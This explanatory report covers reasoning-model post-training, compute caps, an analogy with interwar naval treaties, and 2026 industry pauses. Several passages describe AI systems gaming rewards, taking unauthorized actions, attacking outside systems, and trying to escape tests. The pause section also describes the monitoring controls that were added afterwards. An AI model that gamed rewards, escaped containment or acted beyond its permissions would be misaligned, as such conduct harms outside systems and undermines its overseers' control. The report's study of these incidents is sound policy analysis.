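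In each round of this reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program scored the answers, and the training algorithm compared each score with the average for the same question. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct answer is 1.7 standard deviations above average and a wrong one 0.6 below. The algorithm then makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, roughly in proportion to these figures. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from a recent version of itself.

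DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds, which produced more than five million answers. The model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, because none is better than the average. Developers therefore need a large supply of questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

The model's score on the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer without anyone asking for this. As it learned to check its work, it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often.

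This first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and ran another round of reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions from an earlier version, and finished with reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

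DeepSeek had already made an ordinary chatbot, V3, from the same base, so we can compare the results of different post-training:

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 39% | 78% | 80% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 59% | 76% | 72% |
| Programming contests (share of human contestants beaten) | 59% | 80% | 96% |
| Repairs to real software | 42% | 43% | 49% |
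| Following instructions about format | 86% | 47% | 83% |

The largest gains were in mathematics and contest programming, where a computer can easily check an answer. Gains in repairing real software were much smaller. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on software repair because the tests take so long to run.

The reported cost of this stage was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours and $5.6 million for V3, according to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). A stage costing about 5 percent as much as V3 therefore doubled the model's score in competition mathematics. The $294,000 excludes salaries and trial runs on smaller models.

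### Longer answers, tools and distillation

Part of R1's improvement came from using more computation for each answer. On a set of 366 competition problems, R1 solved 62 percent and wrote about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 25 percent and wrote about 700. R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

Extra inference compute helped a model much less when it had not learned to use it. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9 to 13 percent. Separate attempts cannot build on each other, whereas a reasoning model can detect a mistake halfway through and start again.

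Giving a model tools can also make it more capable. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Toolformer, a small model that researchers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has about 26 times as many parameters, on tests of facts and mathematics. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1 percent as much compute as pretraining it.

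Distillation, which trains one model to copy a stronger one, spreads these gains to other developers. DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 73 percent on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead put the same small model through a long run of reinforcement learning, which took more compute, it scored only 47 percent.

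Companies also distill their rivals' models. Anthropic said that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

### Measuring the gain in training compute

Before reasoning models existed, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which developers would have had to increase training compute to reach the same score without the enhancement. If the enhanced model does as well as an ordinary one trained with five times the compute, the gain is 5.

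Most of the surveyed enhancements had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, although some methods made each answer a hundred times as expensive. The gains came from other researchers' published results. They often applied to a narrow skill, such as arithmetic for a model that has learned to use a calculator, whereas more pretraining makes a model better at nearly everything.

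Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to reasoning models in 2025 and estimated a gain of about 10 on science and mathematics tests, with a plausible range from 1 to 100. In a comparison of two Claude models, about half the gain came from reasoning training and half from letting the model think for longer. The gain was broader than most earlier ones, since only about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed no improvement. But most such tests have clear right answers, and reasoning models do best on tests of that kind.

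### How companies divide their compute

Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Post-training's share has since grown quickly. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for the reasoning training of o3 as for that of o1, which it had released four months earlier. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. If post-training starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, two tenfold increases bring it level with pretraining.

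Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than it took to pretrain the base model, according to the marketing company Digital Applied.

The largest companies disclose too little to show how they balanced pretraining and post-training in 2026, and outside estimates can be far off. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 at about $1 million, or 20 percent of the cost of pretraining. DeepSeek later published a cost less than a third as high.

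Both stages together account for only a small part of what companies spend on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models, including post-training, took 10 percent of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12 and 23 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax in slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models.

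### Racing without a larger base model

OpenAI's experience suggests that a leading company can compete for a long time without a larger base model. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. Epoch AI is less sure and thinks o3 may have had a newer base. If SemiAnalysis is right, a cap that froze pretraining at GPT-4o's level would have allowed all of this progress.

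Competition seems to have pushed OpenAI toward post-training. Epoch AI thinks the company probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because post-training a smaller model gave quick results when Anthropic was ahead in coding. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too long. OpenAI chose the faster route even though nothing limited its pretraining, and a cap would give every company another reason to do the same.

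Free base models let companies that have never pretrained a large model join the race. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. Cursor continued the pretraining on code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The next version, Composer 2.5, has the same base and came third in an independent ranking of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It rivaled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a lower price. A strict pretraining cap might cover the continued pretraining but not the reinforcement learning.

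Some proposed limits would have the same gap. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shared Anthropic's figures but pointed out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. The other measurements are therefore important, because a company could stay within a limit on loss alone and keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

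### Why the gains may flatten

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how reinforcement learning improves a fixed model. They found that its success rate on mathematics problems follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C* is the compute used for reinforcement learning, *M* is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 1, 9 times *M* yields 90 percent of the possible gain, and 99 times *M* yields 99 percent. A company that keeps the same base model and method would soon need large increases in compute for very small gains.

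A better base model raises the level of performance that post-training can reach. In the same experiments, a larger model reached a higher success rate than a smaller one could. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models also learn more from the same amount of compute. DeepSeek's first attempts with small models did not meaningfully improve AIME results, because the models' answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. Rush likewise reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better pretraining improved the later results of reinforcement learning.

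However, a better method can also raise the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52 to 61 percent on the same base model by making one part of the calculation more precise. They tested mainly mathematics and fairly small models, so a frontier company training on many kinds of problems might get further before its gains flatten.

Reinforcement learning on this scale is also no longer cheap. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains," but that companies were rapidly increasing this spending to hundreds of millions and billions. Later that year, Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks, according to a press report that Barber and Denain cite. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language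 Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for those with fewer resources, as pretraining did around 2023.

Displacement is easier to control when it requires a lot of compute. A university laboratory could produce an improvement that needs little compute, but inspectors can much more easily find a run that needs thousands of chips for weeks. If reinforcement learning needs about as much compute as pretraining, a cap on total training compute can cover both.

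### Two caps compared

The following example uses invented numbers to compare a cap on pretraining with a cap on all training. Measure compute in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A company pretrains a model with *P* units and post-trains it with *R* units. Post-training multiplies the value of the pretraining by

1 + 9*R*/(*R* + 10),

which rises toward a ceiling of 10, the gain that Epoch AI estimated for early reasoning models. It has the same form as Khatri and colleagues' curve with *B* equal to 1. The product is the model's effective compute, meaning the pretraining that a model without post-training would need to match it.

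The company's current model used 80 units of compute for pretraining and 20 for post-training. Post-training multiplies the value of the pretraining compute by 7, so the model's effective compute is 560 units. The company now has 400 units for its next model.

| | Pretraining | Post-training | Multiplier | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80 | 20 | 7.0 | 560 |
| Next model, no cap | 350 | 50 | 8.5 | 2,975 |
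| Next model, pretraining capped at 80 | 80 | 320 | 9.7 | 778 |
| Next model, total capped at 100 | 80 | 20 | 7.0 | 560 |

Without a cap, the company does best by putting about 350 units into pretraining, and its effective compute increases more than fivefold. The cap on pretraining limits the increase to 39 percent, but if the company uses all its compute, it does more than six times as much post-training as it would without a cap. Under the cap on total compute, the company's effective compute doesn't increase unless it finds a better method.

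Whether the company would use all 320 units depends on how much it would gain from a slightly better model. The first 100 would bring effective compute to 735, and the other 220 would add only 6 percent. A company with loyal customers might stop at 100. If customers always switched to whichever model was slightly better, the company might use the rest, and its rivals would have the same reason to do so.

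Neither cap stops researchers from finding better methods. If they found a way to double the ceiling from 10 to 20, effective compute would nearly double, to 1,093, even under the cap on total compute. Companies look for such methods by running experiments, and Denain and Wu's figures suggest that research outside the final training runs uses most of the compute. A cap on each model's final training run would therefore leave much of the race unrestricted.

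The total cap would also need to count compute that someone else had spent. Suppose a newcomer downloads a free base model that took 60 units to pretrain. If the cap counts only the newcomer's own compute, the newcomer can add 100 units of post-training and reach 551, almost level with the leader. If the cap also counts the original 60, the newcomer can add only 40 and reaches 492. Distillation raises a similar problem, and Epoch AI asks whether a small model's compute should include that of the larger model that produced its training data.

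The level of the cap also matters. The 100 units in the example are 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so a cap at that level would have permitted them even if it had counted both stages.

### Inference beyond the reach of a training cap

Even a complete cap on training compute leaves companies free to use more compute when a model answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined existing rules that impose duties above a threshold of training compute and found that none imposes duties on inference.

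*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough inference could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as one above it. It suggests a lower threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining instead of 10²⁶. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one draft treaty would limit post-training separately, to 10²³ FLOP.

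The main obstacle to racing through inference is its cost. A company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. The researcher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer answers, and that scaling it up about 10,000 times brings the same benefit as scaling up inference 100 times. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that this comparison rests on little data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. If Ord is right, a race under a training cap would favor the companies that could afford the most chips to run their models.

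### Rewards that teach models to cheat

More reinforcement learning could add risks of its own. A model trained this way learns whatever raises its score, which may differ from what its developers want. If a programming task rewards passing a set of tests, for example, a model may learn to cheat on the tests instead of writing a working program, which researchers call reward hacking.

For questions without a checkable answer, DeepSeek trained R1 using a second model that scored how helpful each response was. As training continued, the scores rose while R1's results in programming contests fell. DeepSeek then limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in R1's final stage. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings had a similar flaw.

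The consequences can be more serious when a model can act on its own. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after their models took unauthorized actions in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both named their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the problem. Redwood Research, an outside group that studied the OpenAI case, concluded that the models were seeking a high score and were not pursuing a longer-term scheme.

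A cap that covers only pretraining could make such failures more common. Companies would need many new reinforcement learning environments, and someone has to check each one for ways to earn the reward without doing the task. Those checks take time, so a company in a hurry might cut them. The cap would also limit how capable the base models become, which should make each failure less dangerous. Which effect is larger depends on how much extra reinforcement learning the companies do.

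Post-training for reasoning may also weaken a model's existing safeguards. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of requests designed to get around safeguards, compared with 36 percent for V3. An external filter reduced R1's figure to 4 percent, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter. Because later improvements can make a released model more dangerous, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protections applied before a model reaches capabilities considered hazardous.

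A cap on total training compute would restrain reinforcement learning, but it could also restrict safety training. Kaplan notes that reinforcement learning trains models to be honest and harmless as well as to write code and solve science problems. An agreement could exempt safety training, but inspectors would struggle to separate it from the rest when a single run includes both. Companies would then have to choose how much of their limited compute to use for safety. DeepSeek faced a similar tradeoff on a small scale when it added a reward for reasoning in a single language. In a test on a smaller model, the reward made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly lowered the model's coding score. DeepSeek kept the reward, but a company trying to beat a close rival on a coding test might drop it.

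## The Washington Naval Treaty and the move from battleships to cruisers

A cap on pretraining would leave companies free to compete through post-training. Similarly, the great naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit their largest warships but not the number of smaller ones.

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a race in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried the biggest guns. The United States and Japan both had large building programs, and the British navy wanted eight new ships in response. These would have cost £84 million, as much as Britain's entire naval budget for 1920–21, according to *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982).

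### What the treaty limited

When the naval powers met in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegates by listing the ships each country should give up. He proposed that the United States scrap or cancel 30 capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 25. Many of these were old, unfinished or only planned. The three countries, along with France and Italy, signed a treaty close to his plan in February 1922.

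With a few exceptions, they agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) also sets the total tonnage to which each country could later rebuild its fleet:

| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
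| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

A new capital ship could weigh at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches, measured across the barrel. Other warships, apart from aircraft carriers, could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to 8 inches. The treaty did not limit how many of these smaller warships a country could build.

Hughes had wanted to apply similar ratios to smaller ships, including cruisers, which were fast, medium-sized warships that scouted for the battle fleet and guarded merchant ships. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the British navy, objected that Britain needed enough cruisers to protect its long trade routes, regardless of how many other countries had. France made a similar argument and also wanted to stay ahead of Italy. Nobody was racing to build cruisers at the time, and most navies had plenty of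 small ships left over from the war. Hall concludes that the negotiators could easily leave these ships out to protect the agreement on battleships.

### Cruisers built to the limit

Naval designers soon tried to build the most powerful ship that would escape the rules for capital ships. The result was a cruiser of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, which people called the "Washington cruiser." Hall gives these figures for 1926:

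| | Cruisers of all kinds, built or under construction | New 10,000-ton cruisers under construction | Further 10,000-ton cruisers authorized or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 63 | 11 | 2 |
| United States | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| Japan | 43 | 6 | 4 |

The 31 new ships add up to about 310,000 tons, almost as much as Japan's whole allowance of capital ships. But Hughes had asked the United States and Britain alone to give up more than 1.4 million tons of capital ships. Even allowing for the old ships in that total, the new cruisers replaced only part of what the treaty removed.

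Some of this building would probably have happened without the treaty, because the United States had built no cruisers during the war and lacked modern ones. The treaty had a clearer effect on the size of the ships. Britain later argued that cruisers of 7,500 tons or less, with 6-inch guns, were enough to protect trade, yet between 1922 and 1927 it laid down thirteen of 10,000 tons, all with 8-inch guns. No navy wanted its cruisers outgunned, so the largest size the treaty allowed became normal.

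Japan went further. It declared that two classes of its cruisers weighed 10,000 tons, but they reportedly weighed about 3,000 tons more.

### Why the Geneva conference failed

By early 1927, members of the US Congress were pressing for ten more large cruisers. President Calvin Coolidge wanted to hold down naval spending, so he invited the other four powers to a conference in Geneva to limit smaller ships. France and Italy declined because they did not want further naval limits without an agreement on land and air forces.

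The United States proposed to extend the Washington ratios to cruisers, with 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for itself and Britain. Britain already had about 380,000 tons, including ships under construction. It wanted 70 cruisers, more than it then had, with 25 to accompany the battle fleet and 45 to guard trade. About 12 of the 45 would be refitting or refueling at any time, which left one cruiser for roughly every 2,500 miles of trade route.

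The two countries also wanted different kinds of ship. Britain wanted many small, cheap cruisers and a strict limit on large ones. The United States preferred fewer, larger, long-range ships with 8-inch guns, and wanted to limit total tonnage. The Americans would not discuss numbers of ships before agreeing on tonnage, while the British insisted on securing their 70 ships first. The United States raised its offer to 400,000 tons but insisted on keeping the right to put 8-inch guns on smaller cruisers.

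Hall also blames poor preparation. Each navy had drawn up its demands without finding out what the other could accept, and the admirals then dominated the talks. The British delegates supported a compromise they had worked out with the Japanese, but Beatty rejected it as inadequate and so did the cabinet in London. The conference ended without an agreement in August 1927.

Relations between Britain and the United States then got worse. A leading congressman proposed 71 new warships costing $740 million, and Congress eventually approved 15 cruisers and an aircraft carrier. American naval planners called for urgent work on plans for a war with Britain, even though the two countries had been allies ten years earlier and had already settled their rivalry in battleships.

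### What the London treaty added

In 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan finally agreed in London to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan could have about 70 percent of the American and British tonnage in cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, also extended the halt in building capital ships to the end of 1936 and withdrew nine more capital ships from the fighting fleets. Each country had to report the size and largest gun of each new smaller warship within a month of starting it, and again within a month of finishing it.

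The new limits still exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less and some slow, lightly armed ships of up to 2,000 tons. A more serious gap was that France and Italy did not accept the limits on smaller ships. In talks the next year, France offered to limit its submarines to about 82,000 tons, while the treaty limited Britain to about 53,000. An "escalator clause" therefore allowed a country to exceed its limits if construction by countries outside the limits threatened its security.

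For about four years, the treaty did much of what its supporters had hoped. Britain and the United States kept their fleets of smaller ships near their earlier size, well below the new limits. Hall thinks the two countries had been close to a cruiser race that would have taken them far above those limits.

Japan, by contrast, built up to its limits and prepared for the treaty to end. Its 1931 and 1934 building programs included many ships due for completion in 1937, just after the limits were to expire. Japanese delegates walked out of another conference in London in January 1936, and the limits on fleet size lapsed at the end of that year.

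### How much of a pause the treaties bought

The treaty does not fully explain the fall in naval spending. American naval spending roughly halved between 1921 and 1923 and stayed near that level for most of the decade. But British naval spending had already fallen from £334 million in 1918–19 to £84 million in 1920–21, before the Washington conference. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington* (Costlow, 2022) argues that politics generally drives arms control, and that the treaty followed a course the governments had already chosen. In 1919, for instance, Britain had told its armed forces to assume in their planning that there would be no great war for ten years.

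Hall's account suggests that the treaty still mattered. The British and American navies wanted to keep building, and their leaders accepted cuts more readily when rivals were making them too. The cruiser race was also cheaper than the one it partly replaced. The American program of 15 cruisers and a carrier would have cost about $17 million a ship. The eight capital ships the British navy wanted would have cost about £10.5 million each, roughly $40 million at the exchange rate of the time.

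The effect on tension was more mixed. The encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty* says the Washington agreements clearly improved relations between Britain and the United States, but the quarrel over cruisers shows that this improvement was fragile until 1930. Hall nevertheless thinks the treaties removed the possibility of a conflict between the two countries by letting Britain give up its naval supremacy to the United States gracefully.

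According to the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), John Jordan makes a strong case in *Warships After Washington* that the treaty achieved its limited aims and served all five countries fairly well. The pause also slowed the development of new weapons. Hall notes that a battleship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed 15 years earlier.

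Others emphasize the rivalry that remained. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Japan gained important strategic benefits from the limits, but that its naval leaders resented them and wanted an arms race. Hall calls the five-to-three ratio a "disastrous mistake" because it offended Japanese opinion and isolated the politicians who favored cooperation with the West. The ratio also failed to protect the Western powers in Asia, since they had agreed not to fortify their bases near Japan. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian Stephen Pelz dates a new naval race from the failure of the 1936 talks.

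The treaties therefore paused competition in battleships for about 14 years and in cruisers for a shorter time. They may have added to Japanese resentment, but Japan's expansion in China had other causes, and Hall doubts that naval rivalry fueled the Second World War as it had the First.

### Missile launchers and warheads

In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union broadly froze their numbers of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles but set no limit on how many warheads each missile could carry. Each American Minuteman III missile carried three warheads that could hit different targets, so the 550 that the United States deployed could strike up to 1,650 targets without extra launchers. During the 1970s, the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled and the Soviet number roughly tripled. In 1979, the two governments signed a treaty to limit warheads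 per missile, but the US Senate never ratified it.

### When competition moves

These cases differ partly in how well the unlimited weapon could replace the limited one. A cruiser could not fight a battleship, so a navy could not use cruisers to win back the superiority it had given up. An extra warhead on an existing missile, however, could destroy a target just as an extra missile could. We should expect a limit to shift more competition to the unlimited weapon when that weapon is a close substitute.

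Negotiators may not know which substitute will matter most. The navies of the 1920s argued over cruisers with 8-inch guns, which turned out to be of little use in the Second World War because ships seldom fought the gun duels these cruisers were designed for. Aircraft and submarines did far more to make the battleship obsolete. The Washington treaty limited aircraft carriers but not submarines.

It also matters whether the parties can count the substitute. Hall notes that warships were hard to hide, slow to build and easy to compare, which made a naval agreement simpler than one on armies or aircraft. Once governments were willing to limit cruisers, they could. But Japan's overweight cruisers show that outsiders could count ships more easily than check their weight. Warheads were even harder to count, because satellite photographs could show a missile silo but not how many warheads the missile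 inside carried.

Delay makes it harder to extend a limit to the substitute. In 1922, cruisers were not yet a source of rivalry. By 1927, Britain and the United States had building programs to defend and admirals with firm ideas about the ships they needed. Similarly, the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads before it signed SALT I, and because it was ahead, it had less reason to give them up.

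An expiry date can weaken a limit while it is still in force. Japan timed new ships for 1937. In 1931, France had almost reached an agreement with Italy on smaller ships when it claimed the right to start replacing old ships before the end of 1936, as long as it finished them afterward. Italy and Britain objected, and the agreement collapsed.

For AI, post-training is probably a better substitute for pretraining than cruisers were for battleships, though its gains may flatten if the underlying model stays the same. Dario Amodei has compared limits on AI with caps on missiles and, judging by SALT I, such a cap should cover whatever makes each permitted model more powerful. Inspectors could count large groups of chips much as navies counted ships, but they would have more trouble detecting a better training method. Including post-training from the start would be easier than adding it after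 companies had built their plans around its omission. The agreement would also need rules for its expiry, or companies could spend the pause preparing larger training runs to start as soon as it ended. Developers who stayed outside the agreement could cause the same trouble as France and Italy did after 1930, especially if they gave their models away.

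## Training pauses and slowdown pledges at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, and in September the heads of the leading companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. No treaty limits AI training the way treaties limited the naval powers' battleships, and these events are the closest thing so far to a real test of restraint at the frontier.

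Anthropic had raised the idea in June, when it offered to slow down if other developers verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic also published research that month, in which it argued that Claude already wrote most of the new code in the company's own software and that the world had no tools for slowing such progress if it kept compounding. Anthropic was concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

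### The petition of July 2026

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28. Its signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress," and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Pacing here means slowing frontier development without necessarily stopping it.

The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted only the option of a pause, with a third party to support it when the time came.

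On the first day, 1,134 people signed the petition, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list that the programmer akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition as companies within hours.

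Signing committed no company to anything, so the wording is better evidence of how the signers saw their situation. Experts told Nolan that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Verification might be enough in a stag hunt, where a company prefers to be careful if it knows its rivals are being careful. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would also need enforceable rules. By asking for both, the signers allowed for either possibility.

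### Two partial pauses

Both companies paused training after their AI agents had attacked outside systems during security tests. OpenAI's pause came in August. Anthropic disclosed its own around the start of September, which made it the second leading company to do so. Nolan gives these details:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the pause | Two weeks | Several weeks |
| What stopped | Some AI training | Training of unreleased models |
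| New controls | An alert to safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and an automatic pause if they cannot resolve it in that time | A system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person |

OpenAI also shut down the research prototype involved in its incident, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. The company had never meant to release the prototype, so it lost no product by shutting it down. Anthropic cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. It had also been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all.

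A pause in training does not stop a company from selling the models it already has or using them in its own research. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August was temporary, and Anthropic seems to have resumed work on new models quickly. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that a chart Anthropic published in December shows unreleased internal models from August, September and November. Anthropic's pause may have delayed one of these models.

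Some people in the industry credited the petition with the pauses. An OpenAI researcher who writes as Roon called the pauses a possible success for the petition but added, "Next time let's do it proactively." The incidents are at least as good an explanation, since they became public in the same few weeks, and a company whose agents have just escaped from a test has its own reasons to stop and look for the fault.

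The pauses were also short enough to do little competitive harm. Two weeks is about 15 percent of the 93-day lead that the best public model had over the best free one in December. Because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at roughly the same time, neither fell far behind the other. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left for a more capable rival. If she is right, the pressure to keep customers continued during the pauses and helped determine their length.

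Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions by single companies, and thought serious preventive controls were still missing. Predictability matters for racing pressure because a rival that learns of a pause only after it ends cannot plan around it, and so has no reason to slow down too.

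### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

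Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show deception, cheating and hacking, which researchers can now study. He believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

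Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they can check whether it keeps its safety promises and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this step alone. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

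For the third step, Amodei set out possible agreements, from easiest to hardest. Governments might first ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They might then agree to test models for certain dangers before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest agreement would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that doing so might make everyone much safer.

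Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leaders responded the same day. An hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in the early afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction that evening. Altman also promised to bring in outside evaluators. In an interview released that day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

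Most of these statements required little sacrifice, but OpenAI may have given something up by postponing its share sale. The delay may also have protected the company from some of the pressure new shareholders would bring. Anthropic, by contrast, went public in November.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step of Amodei's plan. It generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers tend to lose from such deals. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. Altman replied that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to an antitrust waiver.

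There are good reasons to be wary of a waiver. It might allow an agreement like the one in the two-firm example, where a training cap that left the prize at 100 raised each firm's expected return from 25 to 30 and did little for safety. The leading companies would save the cost of outdoing each other while competing for customers as hard as before. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, made this criticism more bluntly, daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, people would know the pledges were a bid for "regulatory capture," meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

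Amodei also wrote that companies in democracies could slow down by themselves only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed more.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic's speed

METR was already evaluating Anthropic when Amodei's essay appeared. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI itself. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

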